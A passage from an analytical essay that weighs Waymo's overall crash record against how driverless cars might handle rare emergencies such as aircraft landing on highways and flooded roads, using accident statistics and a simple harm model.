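Accident records give a rough idea of how often aircraft come down on roads. For *Emergency Highway Landings in General Aviation* (2017), Holzman and Alex de Voogt searched the NTSB's database for accidents between 2000 and 2013 in which the pilot meant to make an emergency landing on a road. They found 133, or almost ten a year. The aircraft hit vehicles in 29 of them. About 25 people on the ground were injured, two of them seriously and 12 of them in a single accident involving seven vehicles. Nobody in a vehicle died, but 21 people in the aircraft did.

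The true number of road landings is higher, because a landing that does little damage may never enter the accident records. AVweb's *Landing Airplanes On Roads* says the overall risk can't be quantified for this reason. The study also excludes airliners, since it covers only general aviation. In May 2026, a United Boeing 767 flying too low on its approach to Newark struck a light pole on the New Jersey Turnpike, damaging a lorry and slightly injuring its driver, according to Michigan Public's *NTSB says United jet was too slow and too low* (2026). Dashcam video shows the landing gear passing just above the cab, and it is hard to see what any driver could have done.

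Even so, the records allow a much better estimate than the earlier one based on Waymo's mileage. Twenty-nine accidents in 14 years is about two a year. American vehicles travel about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so an aircraft on an emergency landing hits traffic roughly once every 1.5 trillion miles. A fleet driving 5 million miles a week on a typical mix of roads would have one such accident about every 6,000 years. Even if there were ten landings a year and 20 cars had to react to each, the fleet would have to react only about once every 60 years.

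Drivers have sometimes responded very well. Pallini's *A small aircraft was forced to land* reports that when a light aircraft with engine trouble came down on Interstate 40 in North Carolina in 2020, drivers made room for it and no one was injured. To make room, they had to notice the aircraft in time and realise what the pilot wanted.

A landing in North Fort Myers, Florida, on 7 November 2026 is harder to interpret. Brandon Hinson was towing a trailer when a Cessna touched down 20 or 30 feet behind him, bounced into the turn lane and clipped his truck. Nobody was hurt. According to Freedom Bunker's *Plane Clips Pickup Truck In Wild Emergency Landing On Packed Florida Road* (2026), Hinson said he had stopped and was "just trying to stay out of the way". Stopping in front of an aircraft that is still rolling can cause a collision, as the earlier calculation showed, but it is unclear from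 his account whether he stopped before or after the wing reached him.

In other cases, the pilot's choices and luck seem to have mattered more than what drivers did. After the Georgia landing in February 2026, a police captain called it remarkable that the plane hit only three vehicles when it came down among hundreds, according to the Associated Press' *Small plane strikes 3 vehicles in Georgia after making emergency landing* (2026).

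### Interstate 95 in the dark

In December 2025, an aircraft crashed on Interstate 95 after both engines lost power while a pilot and an instructor were practising for the pilot's test the next day. The main fuel tanks were empty, but about 23 gallons remained in auxiliary tanks that neither had selected during their practice manoeuvres. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent index of investigators' files, gives the probable cause as the crew's failure to manage the available fuel.

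The drivers under the plane had very little warning. FOX 13 News' *Father, son escape plane crash by seconds while driving down I-95* describes the aircraft dropping onto a Camry driven by a 57-year-old woman. James Coffey and his son were directly behind her, and their dashcam recorded the crash. The report mentions no evasive move by either driver. It was night, so no shadow on the road could have warned them.

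People were much more useful after the crash. A passer-by, Annie Wigley, pulled the woman out of her car. In WOGX's *911 calls from I-95 plane crash in Brevard County released* (2025), a caller gives the dispatcher the aircraft's registration and reports that the people inside are moving. Neither is likely to have practised for this, but they knew that people in a crashed aircraft may be injured and that a dispatcher needs details. A robotaxi would have to get that kind of general knowledge from a remote worker.

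### Quick reactions against early understanding

A driver who understands a scene may still react more slowly than a self-driving car. Suppose a surprised driver takes 1.5 seconds to start braking and the car takes 0.3 seconds. At 65 mph, the driver travels about 44 metres before braking and the car about 9, so the car stops in about 35 metres less if both detect the danger at the same moment.

Understanding the danger two seconds earlier gains a driver 58 metres, which more than offsets the machine's advantage in reaction time. A driver who reads the warning signs correctly can therefore beat a machine that reacts faster, but only if there are warning signs. There may have been almost none on Interstate 95, and in the Oklahoma near miss, where the aircraft appeared round a curve, quick reactions mattered most.

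Waymo claims an advantage over human drivers in ordinary emergencies. According to Understanding AI, the company says its car that hit a child in Santa Monica braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before the impact, faster than a human could have. Waymo also reports that it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced each driver with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These are the company's own results, and they cover the kinds of crash that commonly kill people.

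### Waymo's average record

The best evidence for driverless cars is their overall crash record. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes that set off an airbag were also 82% less frequent. Crashes that seriously injured or killed someone were 95% less frequent, with about 3 where human drivers would have had 58.

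Waymo bases its human figures on police crash records and mileage from the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also raises the human rate because it assumes that 32% are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. The airbag comparison shows an 82% reduction without any such adjustment, so the adjustment can't explain most of the difference between Waymo's cars and human drivers.

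Outsiders have examined parts of this work. Waymo's researchers published the method in peer-reviewed journals, most recently with data from 56.7 million miles. Anyone can repeat the calculation using the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA. The insurer Swiss Re also worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims. In that comparison, which covered 25 million miles, Waymo's vehicles had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so newer safety equipment probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

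The independent review of 78 serious crashes by Understanding AI supports the same conclusion. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them, including 24 in which the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. In 24 more, someone hit it from another direction. Two crashes involved no contact with the Waymo, and fault was mixed or unclear in the remaining four. The review relied on Waymo's own descriptions, which may favor the company, but a car hit while stopped at a red light is unlikely to be at fault.

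In one of the rear-end crashes, the Waymo had stopped because it detected a "potential nearby emergency vehicle", but the reviewers suspect that there wasn't one.

### How badly a car could do in rare cases

A good average could survive very poor performance in rare emergencies. Let r be the share of all harm on the roads that rare emergencies cause when people drive. Suppose a system cuts the rest of the harm by 80% but does m times as much harm as people in the rare cases. If the total with human drivers is 1, the total with the system is

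(1 − r) × 0.2 + r × m

If r is 1%, the first part is 0.198, and the total reaches the human level only when m is about 80. At m = 10, the total is 0.298, so a system ten times worse than people in rare emergencies would cut overall harm by 70% instead of 80%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows r for all rare emergencies together.

Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a newspaper article reporting that more than 39,000 Americans die in motor vehicle crashes in a year. Fifty-two deaths in flooded vehicles equal roughly 0.13% of that number.

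| Share of human harm from rare emergencies | How many times worse the system must be to cancel its gains |
|---|---|
| 0.13% (roughly, floods alone) | About 600 |
| 1% | 80 |
| 5% | 16 |
| 10% | 8 |

A multiple as large as 600 is hardly possible for aircraft. If the aircraft had hit vehicles in all 133 accidents that Holzman studied, there would have been 4.6 times as many accidents of that kind, though each could also have involved more vehicles or worse injuries. The multiple could be larger for floods. If human drivers enter impassable water once in every 200 times they meet it, a system that always entered would do so 200 times as often. That is still less than 600, but the 1 in 200 is a guess, and floods are only one of many rare emergencies.

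The calculation is a strong argument that driverless cars can save lives without reasoning like people. It doesn't justify leaving a known flood defect unfixed when the company could fix it, because the cars would still save lives at junctions after the fix.

### Harm and uncertainty behind the average

Waymo's averages leave out some of the most relevant events. All 271.3 million miles come from Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta, so they exclude the car that the flood swept away in San Antonio. The main comparison also counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo. That rule matches the way police count vehicles, but it excludes the US 101 stop, where other vehicles collided without touching the Waymo. An ambulance delayed 40 minutes by a robotaxi doesn't appear in any crash rate, even if the patient dies. Human drivers block ambulances too,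 but no one seems to have a comparable figure for them.

Waymo has also driven too few miles to show much about how its cars handle rare emergencies. At the national rate of 52 flood deaths a year over 3.2 trillion miles, human drivers would have had about 0.004 flood deaths in Waymo's mileage. A fleet with 50 times that death rate would probably still have had none. *Driving to safety*, a 2016 paper, estimated that proving reliability on deaths and injuries could take hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles. Waymo has now reached the lower end of that range, but it doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it still has too few miles for one. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts are also concerned that the cars stay on urban roads mapped in advance.

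Waymo argues that its crash rate would not be so low if its software couldn't handle many of the challenging situations people face, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car or another driver running a red light. The argument works well for hazards like these, which a large fleet encounters regularly, but not for a crashing aircraft, which the fleet may never have encountered.

The result also depends on which human drivers the cars are compared with. Waymo compares its cars with everyone on the road, including drunk and distracted drivers, because mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers don't exist. This is the right comparison for estimating how many injuries the cars prevent today. The draft UN rules set a higher standard, that of a competent and careful driver, who turns round at a flooded road. A car that drives into floodwater no more often than the average driver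 could still fall short of that standard.

Cars in a fleet tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 500 cars each have a 2% chance of entering a flooded underpass. If their errors are independent, about 10 will enter, and more than 20 would be surprising. If they all run the same software and meet the same conditions, there might be a 2% chance that all 500 enter. The average is 10 in both cases, but the second could overwhelm a city's rescuers in one night. Real fleets fall somewhere in between, since the cars reach the water at different times and angles. Human errors aren't fully independent either, because drivers follow each other into water.

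A company can at least correct a shared fault in every car at once, even if its first attempt fails. Human drivers cannot all be corrected at once, and about as many people died in flooded vehicles each year in the early 2020s as around 2010.
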